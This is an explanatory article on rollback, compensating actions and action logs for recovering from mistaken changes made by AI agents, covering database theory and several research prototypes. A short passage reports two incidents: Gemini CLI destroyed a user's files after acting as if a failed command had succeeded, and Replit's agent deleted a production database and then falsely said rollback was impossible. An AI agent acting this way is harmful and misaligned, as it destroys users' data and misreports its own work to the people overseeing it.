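# Rollback, compensating actions and action histories for recovering from changes made by AI

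## What it means to undo a change made by an AI system

Rollback, compensating actions and action histories are ways to recover from a wrong change to a computer system. A rollback returns the system to a state it was in before the change. A compensating action offsets an earlier action that can't simply be erased, as a refund offsets a charge. An action history, or action log, is an ordered record of each action, who or what took it, what it affected, who authorized it and what resulted. Database engineers have relied on all three for decades. They are now also needed for AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools over several steps, because these agents sometimes make mistakes when they edit files, change settings, delete data or move money.

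Suppose a company runs software for its business customers on rented cloud machines, and on Monday it asks an AI agent to cut the bill. The agent finds a customer paying for far more capacity than it uses. It edits the configuration file that sets how many servers run the customer's service, lowering the number from six to two. It also deletes a storage volume (a virtual hard disk) that no machine has read for weeks. The customer paid $600 in advance for the larger service, so the agent refunds $200 and emails the customer to explain. On Tuesday the company learns that the customer needs all six servers and the data on the volume for its end-of-quarter accounts.

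### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects

Several research groups sort agents' actions into the same three classes, which *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines most exactly. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was: exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where id is the operation that changes nothing. An action is compensatable if it has no exact inverse but some further action brings the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such action exists or if the cost of taking it is prohibitive.

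The definitions describe a result, but an operator also needs to know beforehand which class an action falls in. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a test. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and that no outside party has already seen, received or acted on the changed state. The answer can also change over time, because saved copies expire.

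The configuration file passes this test, so it is reversible. The company keeps it in a version-control system that stores every earlier version, the agent had the right to write the new version and so can write the old one, and no outsider reads it. But if the service turned requests away during the night it ran on two servers, going back to six does not answer them.

Deleting a storage volume can be reversible, partly recoverable or irreversible, depending on what somebody did before the agent started. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the data is gone once someone deletes the volume, unless the customer had already taken a snapshot (a copy of the volume at one moment) or set a retention rule, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026). Restoring last week's snapshot brings back last week's data but not anything written since. A retention rule, an option announced in AWS's *Recycle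 Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), moves the deleted volume to a recycle bin, from which the customer can recover all of it until a preset period runs out. The agent may still be unable to recover it, because users have no permission to work with volumes in the bin by default, according to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* (2026). AWS charges the same price for a volume in the bin as for any other, so if the agent deleted the volume to save money, the saving begins only when the volume can no longer be recovered.

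The refund is compensatable except during a short period when it may still be possible to cancel it. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, a business can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard. An agent could not do this through the programming interface it would normally use. After that, the company has to charge the customer the $200 again, as Stripe's *Canceling a refund* advises. This may correct the balance, but the customer has an e-mail promising the money and may not agree to pay.

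Gmail gives the sender of an e-mail five seconds by default, and at most 30, to cancel it (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that nobody can recall it, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent e-mail. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensatable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where someone can delete the stored message. The two positions fit different mistakes. A correction fixes the problem if the agent gave the wrong date for the change of service, but achieves nothing if the agent attached another customer's prices, since the recipient now knows them.

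Waghmare and Sufi use five levels, adding one for actions without any effect and one for damage that only a human, an outside process or unlimited effort can repair. Of the 536 tools they labelled, 203 change something, and they marked 115 of those as irreversible. These labels are drafts and involve a lot of judgment. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels and 67 were more severe. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who can perform the recovery and whether an outsider has observed the change, which nobody can tell from a tool's name.

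### Five ways to respond

The company can respond in several ways. Some of them use a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a system's state that someone can restore.

| Response | What it needs | In the cloud example | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry: send a request again | A service that can recognise a repeat | Repeat the refund request after a timeout | One refund, or two |
| Rollback: return to an earlier state | A checkpoint and the right to write it back | Put Monday's configuration file back | The old state, without anyone's later edits |
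| Compensating action: offset the effect | Details of the original action and an operation that offsets it | Charge the customer $200 again | Both transactions, and any fees |
| Roll forward: repair with a further change | A correct diagnosis | Keep the current file and set the number of servers to six | A new state that includes later edits |
| Staging: hold an effect back until someone has checked it | A place to hold it and a check worth having | Keep the refund and the e-mail in a queue | Nothing if the check fails, a delay if it succeeds |

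A retry is often the right first response to a failed step. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for designers of cloud software, recommends retrying first and compensating only if the step keeps failing. Retrying is dangerous after a lost acknowledgement, when the action succeeded but the confirmation never reached the agent. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a $1,200 subscription renewal in which the payment service takes the money and the connection then drops. The agent receives only a timeout, sends the request again and charges the customer twice. In the cloud example, Stripe would block refunds totalling more than the original $600 charge, but the agent refunded only $200, so a duplicate would go through. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and carry out the request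 only once.

Rollback is attractive because it doesn't require understanding the fault. For the same reason, it is dangerous once other people have made changes. If a colleague edits a configuration file after an agent does, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erases both edits. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with small text files, and restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time.

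A compensating action can leave a colleague's work intact, but someone has to design one for each kind of action. Microsoft stresses that the result need not match the starting state, that business rules may limit what can be undone (a cancelled flight may not be fully refunded), and that compensation can itself fail partway. Each step of the compensation must therefore be safe to repeat. For a task with many steps, engineers may prepare a compensating action for each step, an arrangement called a saga.

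Sometimes it is better to roll forward, which means making a further change instead of restoring the earlier state. Microsoft gives the example of a traveller who has booked three flights and then finds no room at the chosen hotel. Booking a different hotel is better than cancelling the flights. For the configuration file, rolling forward means changing one number in the current version, which keeps the colleague's edit. But somebody must identify the right number while the service is still having problems, and if they get it wrong, they will add a second bad change to the first.

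Staging avoids the need for recovery by postponing the effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts the agent's local changes in a shadow copy and its outward-facing actions in an outbox. Software then checks the chain of actions together and either releases them all or discards them all. If the company had worked this way, a check on whether the customer had agreed to a smaller service could have stopped the file edit, the deletion, the refund and the e-mail at once. Gmail's cancellation period uses the same idea but lasts only seconds. In both cases, a message that has left the outbox is as hard to recall as any other.

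### What the record has to hold

To roll back, the company must know that the agent changed the file and the volume, in what order, and which saved copies are older than the changes. To compensate, it must know which charge the agent refunded, how much it returned, and whether the refund went through. A log with only four entries (edited file, deleted volume, issued refund, sent e-mail) omits most of these details, so it is of little use for either.

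Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define measures for this difference in *Auditable Agents*. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct each one. A log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data has good coverage but poor fidelity. They also want the record to include context such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals. If a policy check stopped the agent's first e-mail and a manager approved a reworded one, an investigator who finds only the second will misjudge what happened. The record also needs protection against undetected changes, which matters if the agent under investigation can write to its own log.

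In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to a conventional script, which can log who ran it, on which object, when, and what changed. The script can also write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact operation that restores it. Microsoft likewise has the system record each step, and how to undo it, while the original work is still running. It may be too late to do this afterwards, because once the agent has overwritten a six with a two, the file no longer shows that the number was six.

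Even a complete action history cannot restore a volume whose contents nobody saved. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, lists preparations that data systems already use, including journals that log an operation before it happens, versioned data and read-only backups. All of them must be in place before the mistake. The history should also record the deadlines for undoing actions. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that an AI model operates, proposes that every service return an "undo context" with its response, stating the limits on undoing the call. If one call triggers others, the service can pass on the earliest deadline. Under that rule, the deadline for the four actions together is at most 30 seconds after the agent sent the e-mail.

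### Why recovery matters more when an agent acts

A careless human administrator could have made all four changes, but an agent can make them within a minute, so that the time for cancelling the e-mail has passed before anyone reads the log. It can also apply the same bad rule, that an unread volume is wasted, to thousands of volumes before the first complaint arrives. Rollback still works fairly well at this scale, because one command can restore a thousand files if the copies exist. Compensation is much less practical, because after a thousand mistaken refunds the company has to ask a thousand customers to return the money.

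Agents also fail to repeat requests exactly. A conventional program that restarts from a checkpoint can resend a request with the same reference number, called an idempotency key, so that a bank can recognise the repeat. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes, returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer and generates a new key on its second attempt. The bank treats this as a new payment, and the payee receives $1,000. In the paper's experiment with a simulated bank, all ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. Ten trials with a single model can't establish how often this happens with agents in general. Still, an idempotency key works only if the repeated request carries the same key, which is a reason to have ordinary software create and store the key instead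 of leaving it to the model.

An agent's account of its own actions can also be unreliable. Vanlightly recounts how Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder, proceeded as if the command had worked, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them into the nonexistent folder. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and then told the owner that rollback was impossible, but rollback worked. Vanlightly concludes that people or separate systems may have to handle recovery, because the error that caused the damage can also make the repair fail.

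### Three things a user may want back

A user who asks for an undo may want to restore the agent's own state, restore the system it worked on, or reverse the outcome in the world. Zhai and colleagues call the agent's own state its epistemic state, which consists of the conversation so far and the information the agent has gathered. This state is only data, so software can always restore it to an earlier point.

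Several products can return an agent's session to an earlier state, under names such as "rewind", and users can easily assume that this undoes more than it does. Google warns developers who use its Agent Development Kit that rewinding restores only the data of one session, and that they must repair external systems themselves. If a company's agent deletes a storage volume and the company rewinds only the session, the deletion disappears from the conversation but the volume stays deleted. The rewind function in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, also reverses edits that the agent made directly to files, but not changes it made to files by running shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer.

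A partial undo of this kind can do harm. In Google's design, the log keeps the rewound requests for auditing, but the model no longer receives them. The cloud agent would resume its task with no record of the $200 refund in its context, and might well issue the refund again.

Checkpoints and snapshots can restore the state of the system, such as six servers, the old volume and the right rows in a database. The outcome in the world also includes external effects, which are results in systems or people outside the agent's control. By the time the company has its servers running again on Tuesday afternoon, the customer may have missed its reporting deadline, spent the refund and started looking for another supplier. As Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *Task-State Governance*, "a checkpoint is not time travel." Their prototype, TaskVM, displays the values the user wants, the facts that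 must not change and what the applications currently show. A separate verifier inspects the screen afresh before it accepts an agent's report of success. A similar check could confirm the number of servers, the contents of the volume and the customer's balance, but the company would have to ask the customer about the external effects.

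## What the theory of recovery can guarantee

Recovery can be exact inside a single database. Engineers group related changes into a transaction, which the database carries out completely or not at all. For example, if a company keeps its own balance and its customers' balances in one database, moving $200 to a customer means subtracting it from the company's balance and adding it to the customer's. If the power fails between those two changes, the $200 disappears unless they are in the same transaction.

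### Write-ahead logging

Databases prevent this with write-ahead logging, which is a rule about order. Before the database writes a change to the stored data, it must write a description of that change to a log, on storage that survives a crash. The transfer then goes as follows:

1. The database logs that the company's balance falls from $1,000 to $800, then makes the change.
2. It logs that the customer's balance rises from $50 to $250, then makes the change.
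3. It logs that the transaction has committed, which means that it is complete and permanent.

Suppose the power fails after step 1. When the database restarts, ARIES, a recovery algorithm from IBM that many commercial databases use, goes through the log in three phases. It first finds the transactions that had not committed, in this case the transfer. Next it repeats any logged changes that had not reached the disk, which returns the data to its exact state at the moment of the crash. Finally it works backwards through the unfinished transactions and restores the old values, so the company has its $1,000 again. The database logs these reversals too, so if the power fails again during the repair, the next restart continues from the last logged reversal and doesn't reverse the same change twice.

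Bernstein, Goodman and Hadzilacos write in *Recovery algorithms for database systems* that recovery leaves a database with only the updates of transactions that ran to completion. This is a strong guarantee against crashes, but the cloud company's agent completed its changes without crashing. A database would preserve those changes like any others, and standard recovery has no means of undoing them. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe such a transaction as "committed erroneously", meaning that the system worked correctly but somebody later finds an outside reason why the change should not have happened.

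The company could keep the agent's whole task inside one transaction and commit it only after a person has checked the result. But databases usually lock the data a transaction touches until it commits, so that nobody else can act on half-finished changes. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) found this impractical for transactions that last hours or days, because everyone else has to wait and deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other's locks, become more common. In one analysis it cites, the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a task that touches twice as much data would deadlock 16 times as often. Database locks also don't cover outside systems, such as a payment company's or a customer's inbox.

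### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the long task into steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits immediately and releases its locks. For every step except the last, a programmer supplies a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything succeeds
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, if the saga stops after step j, where j can be anything from 0 to n − 1

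Suppose the cloud company moves its customer to a smaller plan in three steps. T1 returns four of the customer's six servers to a shared pool, T2 refunds $200, and T3 changes the contract in the sales system. C1 takes four servers back out of the pool, and C2 charges the customer $200. If the sales system rejects the new contract, C2 runs and then C1. If the refund fails, only C1 runs. T3 needs no compensation because the saga ends when T3 commits.

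The drawback of releasing the locks early is that other people can see and use the results of T1 and T2 before anyone knows whether T3 will succeed. Suppose the pool held ten free servers and T1 raised that to 14. Another customer then takes three, leaving 11. C1 has to subtract four, leaving seven, because writing back the original ten would count the other customer's three servers as free. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about airline seats, where cancelling a booking means subtracting one from the current number of reservations. But if the other customer takes 12 servers, only two remain, and C1 cannot subtract four.

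Each step also has to leave the data in a consistent state, since others may read it before the next step runs. In another of the paper's examples, a saga withdraws money from one account in its first step, holds the amount in the program's memory, and deposits it in another account in its third step. An audit that runs between those steps finds money missing. Recording the amount in the database as funds in transit prevents this. An AI agent can easily create the same problem if it records a half-finished transfer only in its conversation.

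A compensation can also fail because it contains a bug or needs a file that no longer exists, and running it again will probably produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that the system is then stuck, since it can neither finish the compensation nor abandon it. They suggest preparing an alternative version of the code, or having a programmer repair the original by hand while the saga waits. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, because a waiting saga holds no locks. So the guarantee of "all steps or full compensation" holds only if every compensation eventually works, perhaps with human help.

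Recovering from a saga also depends on its compensating code surviving. A database can reverse an unfinished transaction from the old values in its log, even if the program that made the changes is gone, but a saga has to run its compensating program. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose saving that program in safe storage before the step it reverses commits.

Where compensations are too hard to write, a designer can choose to recover only by going forward. The system saves its position before every step and, after a crash, repeats the interrupted step until it succeeds. This suits a bank that computes interest on thousands of accounts. It would not help with T3 if the sales system will always reject the contract.

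### When compensation leaves other people's work intact

Korth and colleagues worked out when a compensation can remove one transaction without disturbing those that came after it. Let T be the mistaken transaction, CT its compensation, and dep(T) the dependent transactions, which are those that read something T wrote. Start from a state S and run T, the dependent transactions and CT. Call this history X. Then imagine running only the dependent transactions from the same starting state, and call that history Y. The compensation is sound if some such Y gives

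X(S) = Y(S),

which means that the data end up as they could have been if T had never happened.

The paper imposes some basic requirements on any compensation. If no other transaction has read what T wrote, CT must have the same effect as a plain undo. Other transactions must see the data either before CT or after it, never halfway through. Given these requirements, the compensation is sound whenever every operation of the dependent transactions commutes with every operation of CT, meaning that their order makes no difference. CT can then be moved earlier in the history, past all the dependent transactions, until it directly follows T and the two cancel out.

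Addition and subtraction commute. In the server example, the pool goes from 10 to 14, then to 11 when the other customer takes 3, then to 7 after the compensation. It would also have ended at 7 without the saga. A decision based on a number does not commute with changing that number. In the paper's airline example, a flight has 100 seats and 95 reservations, and the airline has already refused 10 requests. T reserves the last 5 seats, so the airline refuses the next request, which is for 3 seats. CT then cancels T's reservations, leaving 95 reservations and 11 refusals, whereas without T there would have been 98 reservations and 10 refusals. Korth and colleagues consider this outcome unsound but intuitively acceptable. It is acceptable for the airline's records, but the people who wanted the 3 seats may have paid more for another flight.

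The paper also proves weaker results, in which the two final states need only share some important property, such as a flight never having more reservations than seats. Several of the theorems apply only to dependent programs without branches, and the authors concede that many transactions in practical systems would not qualify. They recommend showing unfinished results only to transactions that do qualify and making the rest wait. Most AI agents would have to wait, because they choose nearly every step based on what they have just read.

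The theory does not cover some of the hardest cases. Korth and colleagues require that a compensation, once started, must finish, and that the system must resume it after a crash. Whoever builds the system must meet this requirement, and no theorem shows that a bank or a customer will cooperate. Korth and colleagues also leave out what they call "real" actions, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile. The later survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* describes many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory.

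### Output that has already left

Suppose a cash machine pays out $100, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the withdrawal. Its records now include $100 that the customer has already taken. This is the output commit problem, which arises because a system cannot take back what it has released. Before releasing anything, the system must therefore save enough information to ensure it will never have to return to a state from before the release.

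*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) reports that systems that recover from checkpoints and logs usually forbid rollback past the point where output was released. This keeps the records consistent with the outside world, but it also prevents rollback when an operator most wants it, when a mistake is discovered after users have seen its effects.

Brown and Patterson instead allowed rollback past that point and then dealt with the contradictions. They built their system around an e-mail store, a server that receives messages and keeps them for its users. A proxy, a program between the users and the server, records each request before the server processes it. The record describes what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, but not how the server carried it out. Underneath, a storage system takes regular snapshots of everything on the server's disks.

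Imagine that an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly on Monday and it discards good mail until Tuesday. Recovery has three stages:

- **Rewind.** The operator restores Monday's snapshot of the whole server, including its operating system.
- **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter. Any other change is allowed as well, even an upgrade of the mail software.
- **Replay.** The system carries out all the recorded requests again on the repaired server. The lost mail arrives, and users' own deletions and new folders reappear.

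Restoring an ordinary backup would have lost everything since Monday. Copying Monday's and Tuesday's disk changes back onto the server would have restored the damage along with the good work, which is why the proxy records requests rather than disk changes.

Replay can contradict what people have already seen. A corrected filter might remove a message that a user read on Monday evening. The software compares the output of each replayed request with a record of the original output, and if something the user saw has changed or vanished, it puts a message in the mailbox with an explanation and an apology. It doesn't report messages that are merely new, since adding them is usually the purpose of the repair. If the user deleted a message because of its contents and they have since changed, the software can cancel the deletion and let the user decide.

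Rejected mail needed a different solution. When a badly configured server refuses a valid message, the sender normally receives a notice that delivery failed. The sender may then telephone or write to somebody else instead, so a replay should not deliver the message. Brown and Patterson had the server immediately send a provisional notice saying that it would keep trying, and hold back the final notice, typically for four hours. This is a form of staging, and it gives the operator time to fix the mistake before the final notice goes out.

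They tested the prototype with a simulated load of 10,000 users. It added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail and produced roughly 0.45 gigabytes of log per 1,000 users per day. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. Replay handled 8.8 requests per second and the original traffic peaked at 6.7, so replaying an hour of peak traffic would take about 46 minutes. These tests measured speed and storage and involved no human operators. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later evaluated the tool with human participants, and reported benefits for dependability as well as behaviour that needed improvement.

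The design works partly because e-mail is a convenient case. The prototype had to handle only 13 kinds of request, and most people will accept an explanatory note about a changed mailbox. The design also expressly excluded unsending mail that had gone out over the internet. An agent that can use a command line, a browser and a payment service can take many more kinds of action, and an explanatory note is little help to a customer whose data are gone. Replay also relies on repeating recorded requests exactly, whereas an AI agent that restarts from a checkpoint tends to compose new ones, as the duplicated bank transfers showed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that can decide exactly whether a given restore is safe, but it needs a complete record of the execution.

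### The arithmetic of long runs

The theory so far concerns a single mistake, but an agent that works for hundreds of steps has many chances to make one. If each of N independent steps is correct with probability p, the chance of an error-free run is p^N. With p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps and to about 37% at 100.

Wang and colleagues present this only as a baseline, because real steps are not independent and an agent can recover from an error. Some evidence suggests that one error makes the next more likely. When the programming agent SWE-agent ran on GPT-4, an older model, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. Difficult tasks may explain part of that gap, since they produce more failed edits. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence. They inserted mistakes into a model's earlier outputs, and its later accuracy fell.

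To show what recovery can contribute, Wang and colleagues use a model in which a run is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step it moves between them with these probabilities:

| Current state | Next: clean | Next: contaminated | Next: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

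Here q is the chance of a new error, r the chance of recovering from one, and b the chance that an existing error turns into failure. The paper sets q at 0.03 and b at 0.05. Without recovery (r = 0), a run has about a 0.1 chance of reaching step 100 without failing. If r is 0.25, that chance is about 0.6.

A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, so with r = 0.25 it recovers in 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) of cases, or five times out of six. Only one error in six is fatal, which reduces the risk of starting a fatal error from 3% per step to about 0.5%. Recovery delays failure but doesn't prevent it, and with the same values survival drops to about 0.1 again by step 500.

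These parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real agent. Whatever their values, r covers several steps. Someone or something has to notice the error, return to a point before it or correct it another way, and then avoid repeating it. A checkpoint helps only with returning to the earlier point.

The main study in the same paper examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have gone wrong again.

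These figures do not give a value for r. The sample excludes every run that recovered and succeeded, an AI model annotated it, and the verdicts on what a restore would have achieved are judgments based on the records, since nobody reran the agents. The runs also came from sandboxed question-answering and programming tasks, and none changed a third party's system. The three-state model also leaves out such changes. In it, a run that recovers is clean again, even if the agent noticed its mistake only after sending the refund and the e-mail.

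## Software that records an agent's actions and reverses them

Since 2024, several research groups have built software that runs between an AI agent and its tools, records the agent's actions, and uses the record or saved copies to reverse mistakes. Nearly all of these systems are prototypes. An early example is GoEx, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley released in April 2024.

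### Checking results instead of proposals

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code or command an AI model proposes, just as it is easier to judge a cake by tasting it than by checking the recipe. The paper therefore suggests letting the model act first and having a person check the outcome. It accepts that this doesn't suit every task, and that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

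Acting first is reasonable only if the person can reverse a bad result or if it can't do much harm. The proposal therefore relies on undo where possible and otherwise on "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but refuse to let it use a bank account.

GoEx offers two kinds of undo for databases. It can hold a transaction open until the user approves the result, which guarantees a clean reversal but may make other users wait. Or it can make the change at once and have the model write a second command that reverses it. GoEx tests both commands on a small mock database first, since copying the real one would take too many resources. But the model also writes the mock database, so a mistake about the data may make both the undo command and its test wrong.

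For outside services such as the messaging system Slack, GoEx looks up the reverse of each call in a table. If the table has no entry, the model writes a reverse call, and GoEx records whether it worked. This is meant to ensure that the model is "wrong at most once" for each kind of call, but a single mistake may do serious harm if the call deletes customer data. Developers can avoid this risk by filling in the table beforehand and allowing only the calls it contains.

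GoEx confined damage more crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and giving the agent login details for that service only. This would keep an agent with a Slack task away from the user's bank, but it wouldn't limit what the agent did in Slack. The paper's main example is an assistant that sends a sensitive e-mail to the wrong person. Undo can't recall the e-mail, and the assistant can't do its job without permission to send e-mail. Patil and colleagues reported no experiments, so only argument supports their claim about what people find easier to judge.

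### From a failed call to a rollback

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move most of the work of recovery from the model to ordinary software. RAC attaches to the library that a developer used to build an agent, and it intercepts every tool call:

1. RAC writes a log entry with the tool, its inputs and the status "pending".
2. It runs the tool.
3. If the tool succeeds, RAC adds the result and changes the status to "completed".
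4. If the tool fails, RAC changes the status to "failed". If the error looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
5. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job, and tries that.
6. If nothing works, it rolls back everything the agent has done in the task.
7. It tells the agent what failed and what it reversed, so that the agent can plan its next step.

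RAC's rollback relies on pairs of tools, such as one that books a flight and one that cancels the booking. RAC uses the log to work out how the actions depended on each other, and reverses each action before the ones it depended on. For each action, it finds the paired tool, fills in the inputs from the log (for a flight, the booking reference), runs the tool and marks the entry "compensated". RAC has to construct the reverse sequence afterwards because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, whereas the programmer of a saga knows them in advance.

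If a compensation fails, RAC's published procedure stops and reports an error. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but can't rent a car. If the hotel refuses the cancellation, RAC leaves the flight booked, even if the airline would have accepted a cancellation.

The developer can list the pairs, or RAC can ask a language model to find them. RAC can also read them from the tools' descriptions. Perera and colleagues add a field for this to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so whoever builds a tool has to name its reversal only once.

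### One complete log entry

RAC's log entries contain the tool, its inputs, the status and the result. That is enough to cancel a flight, but often not enough to restore a setting. If a tool changes a customer's servers from six to two and returns only "done", the log doesn't contain the number six unless the agent happened to look it up first. A fuller entry for the cloud company's change could look like this:

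| Field | Content of entry 41 |
|---|---|
| Time | Sent Monday 14:03:12, confirmed 14:03:13 |
| Action | set_server_count(customer = C-118, count = 2) |
| Target | The server count in customer C-118's configuration file |
| Prior value | 6 |
| Result | Completed, value now 2 |
| Authority | Task "cut the cloud bill", from the operations manager; the agent's role allows changes to server counts |
| Compensation | set_server_count(customer = C-118, count = prior value), if the count is still 2 |

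Ordinary software can compute the reversal from this entry without a language model:

1. The result is "completed", so there is a change to reverse.
2. The software reads the current server count and compares it with the two that the agent left.
3. If they match, it inserts the prior value into the compensation and runs set_server_count(customer = C-118, count = 6).
4. It reads the count again to confirm that it is six, then writes a new entry that refers to entry 41 and gives two as the prior value.

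If the software finds four servers in the second step, somebody has changed the number since, and it should ask a person before overwriting that change. The authority field shows whom to ask. If the entry still says "pending", the change may have taken effect without a confirmation, so the software has to check the actual count first.

The entry for the $200 refund should specify a new charge instead of a prior value, using the amount and payment reference from the refund's result.

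### Actions without a known compensation

When RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues give the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" counterpart. If RAC raised an error for every tool without a compensating action, it would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

The assumption is correct for a tool that only reads a file, but wrong for the actions that are hardest to repair. If RAC found no compensation for the cloud agent's deletion and e-mail, it would restore the six servers and charge the customer $200, but treat the other two actions as having changed nothing. If Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels are roughly right, the assumption could be wrong for more than half of the tools that change anything.

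Tool descriptions could help by distinguishing tools that change nothing from tools that make changes nobody knows how to reverse. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user decide, or asking a language model whether the tool has side effects, but they leave this to future work.

### Compensations written by a model

A model can also write the compensations. In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model plans the whole task in advance. According to Perera and colleagues, a person then approves the plan, and the model turns it into a saga, including the compensations. Nobody has to prepare pairs of tools by hand, but the model can choose the wrong reversal or give it the wrong inputs.

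Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent, which picks one action at a time and has no added recovery software. All three used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first test was τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The success rates include tasks in which the agent properly handed the customer over to a human. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks and 100% of retail tasks, SagaLLM in 97% and 98%, and the plain agent in 82% and 90%. In the telecom tasks, RAC succeeded 99% of the time and SagaLLM 100%, but RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%.

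A second test used five planning tasks from a benchmark called REALM-Bench. Nearly every run succeeded, including those of the plain agent, so the main difference was the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) used. SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens per task, and RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000. For one of these tasks, the paper reports three RAC successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

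The most relevant test for recovery used three new tasks with failures that the agent's instructions did not mention. Each system tried each task three times:

| Task | Plain agent | Plain agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
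| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC did best, but nine runs per system is a very small sample. Perera and colleagues also wrote the tasks themselves and had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. The results changed when they used a stronger model, GPT-5.4. RAC then failed the group booking in all three runs, and the plain agent handled the permanent machine failures in all three.

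Recovery can go badly when a model directs it. In one extra run, Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM and gave it the task with permanent machine failures. It went through ten rounds of planning, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up. This only wastes computing time in a simulation, but with real bookings each unnecessary cancellation could cost money.

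### Refusing, holding back or scoring an action

Some designs check that an action has a compensation before running it. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that refuses any request that would change an outside service's state if it doesn't know how to reverse the change. Each checkpoint combines a copy of the files and running programs on the agent's machine with a position in the log of outside requests. To return to a checkpoint, the system runs the compensations for all later requests in reverse order and restores the local copy.

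For databases, Planarian derives the compensation from saved data, so it doesn't need a model to work out the reversal. Planarian saves the old values of any rows a command will change, then runs the command and saves the identifiers of the rows it affected. Both saves are in the same transaction as the command, so the change can't happen without them. To reverse the command, Planarian writes back the old values and deletes any rows that the command added.

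The prototype does this only for SQL databases. Refunds or e-mails would need separate rules. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works on. If someone else does, writing back the saved values can erase their changes, as in the example of the shared server pool.

The database experiments measured only how much time Planarian adds. Guo and colleagues recorded an agent using GPT-5.6-luna on 50 database tasks, then replayed its requests with and without Planarian. Saving a checkpoint after every request and rolling back added 3% to the total time. The paper also reports a fifteenfold improvement in "task quality", measured as the score in a Mario video game where the agent could return to a point before its character died. In two other games the score rose by a factor of 1.4. These games have no customers or outside services, so a checkpoint can restore everything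 that matters.

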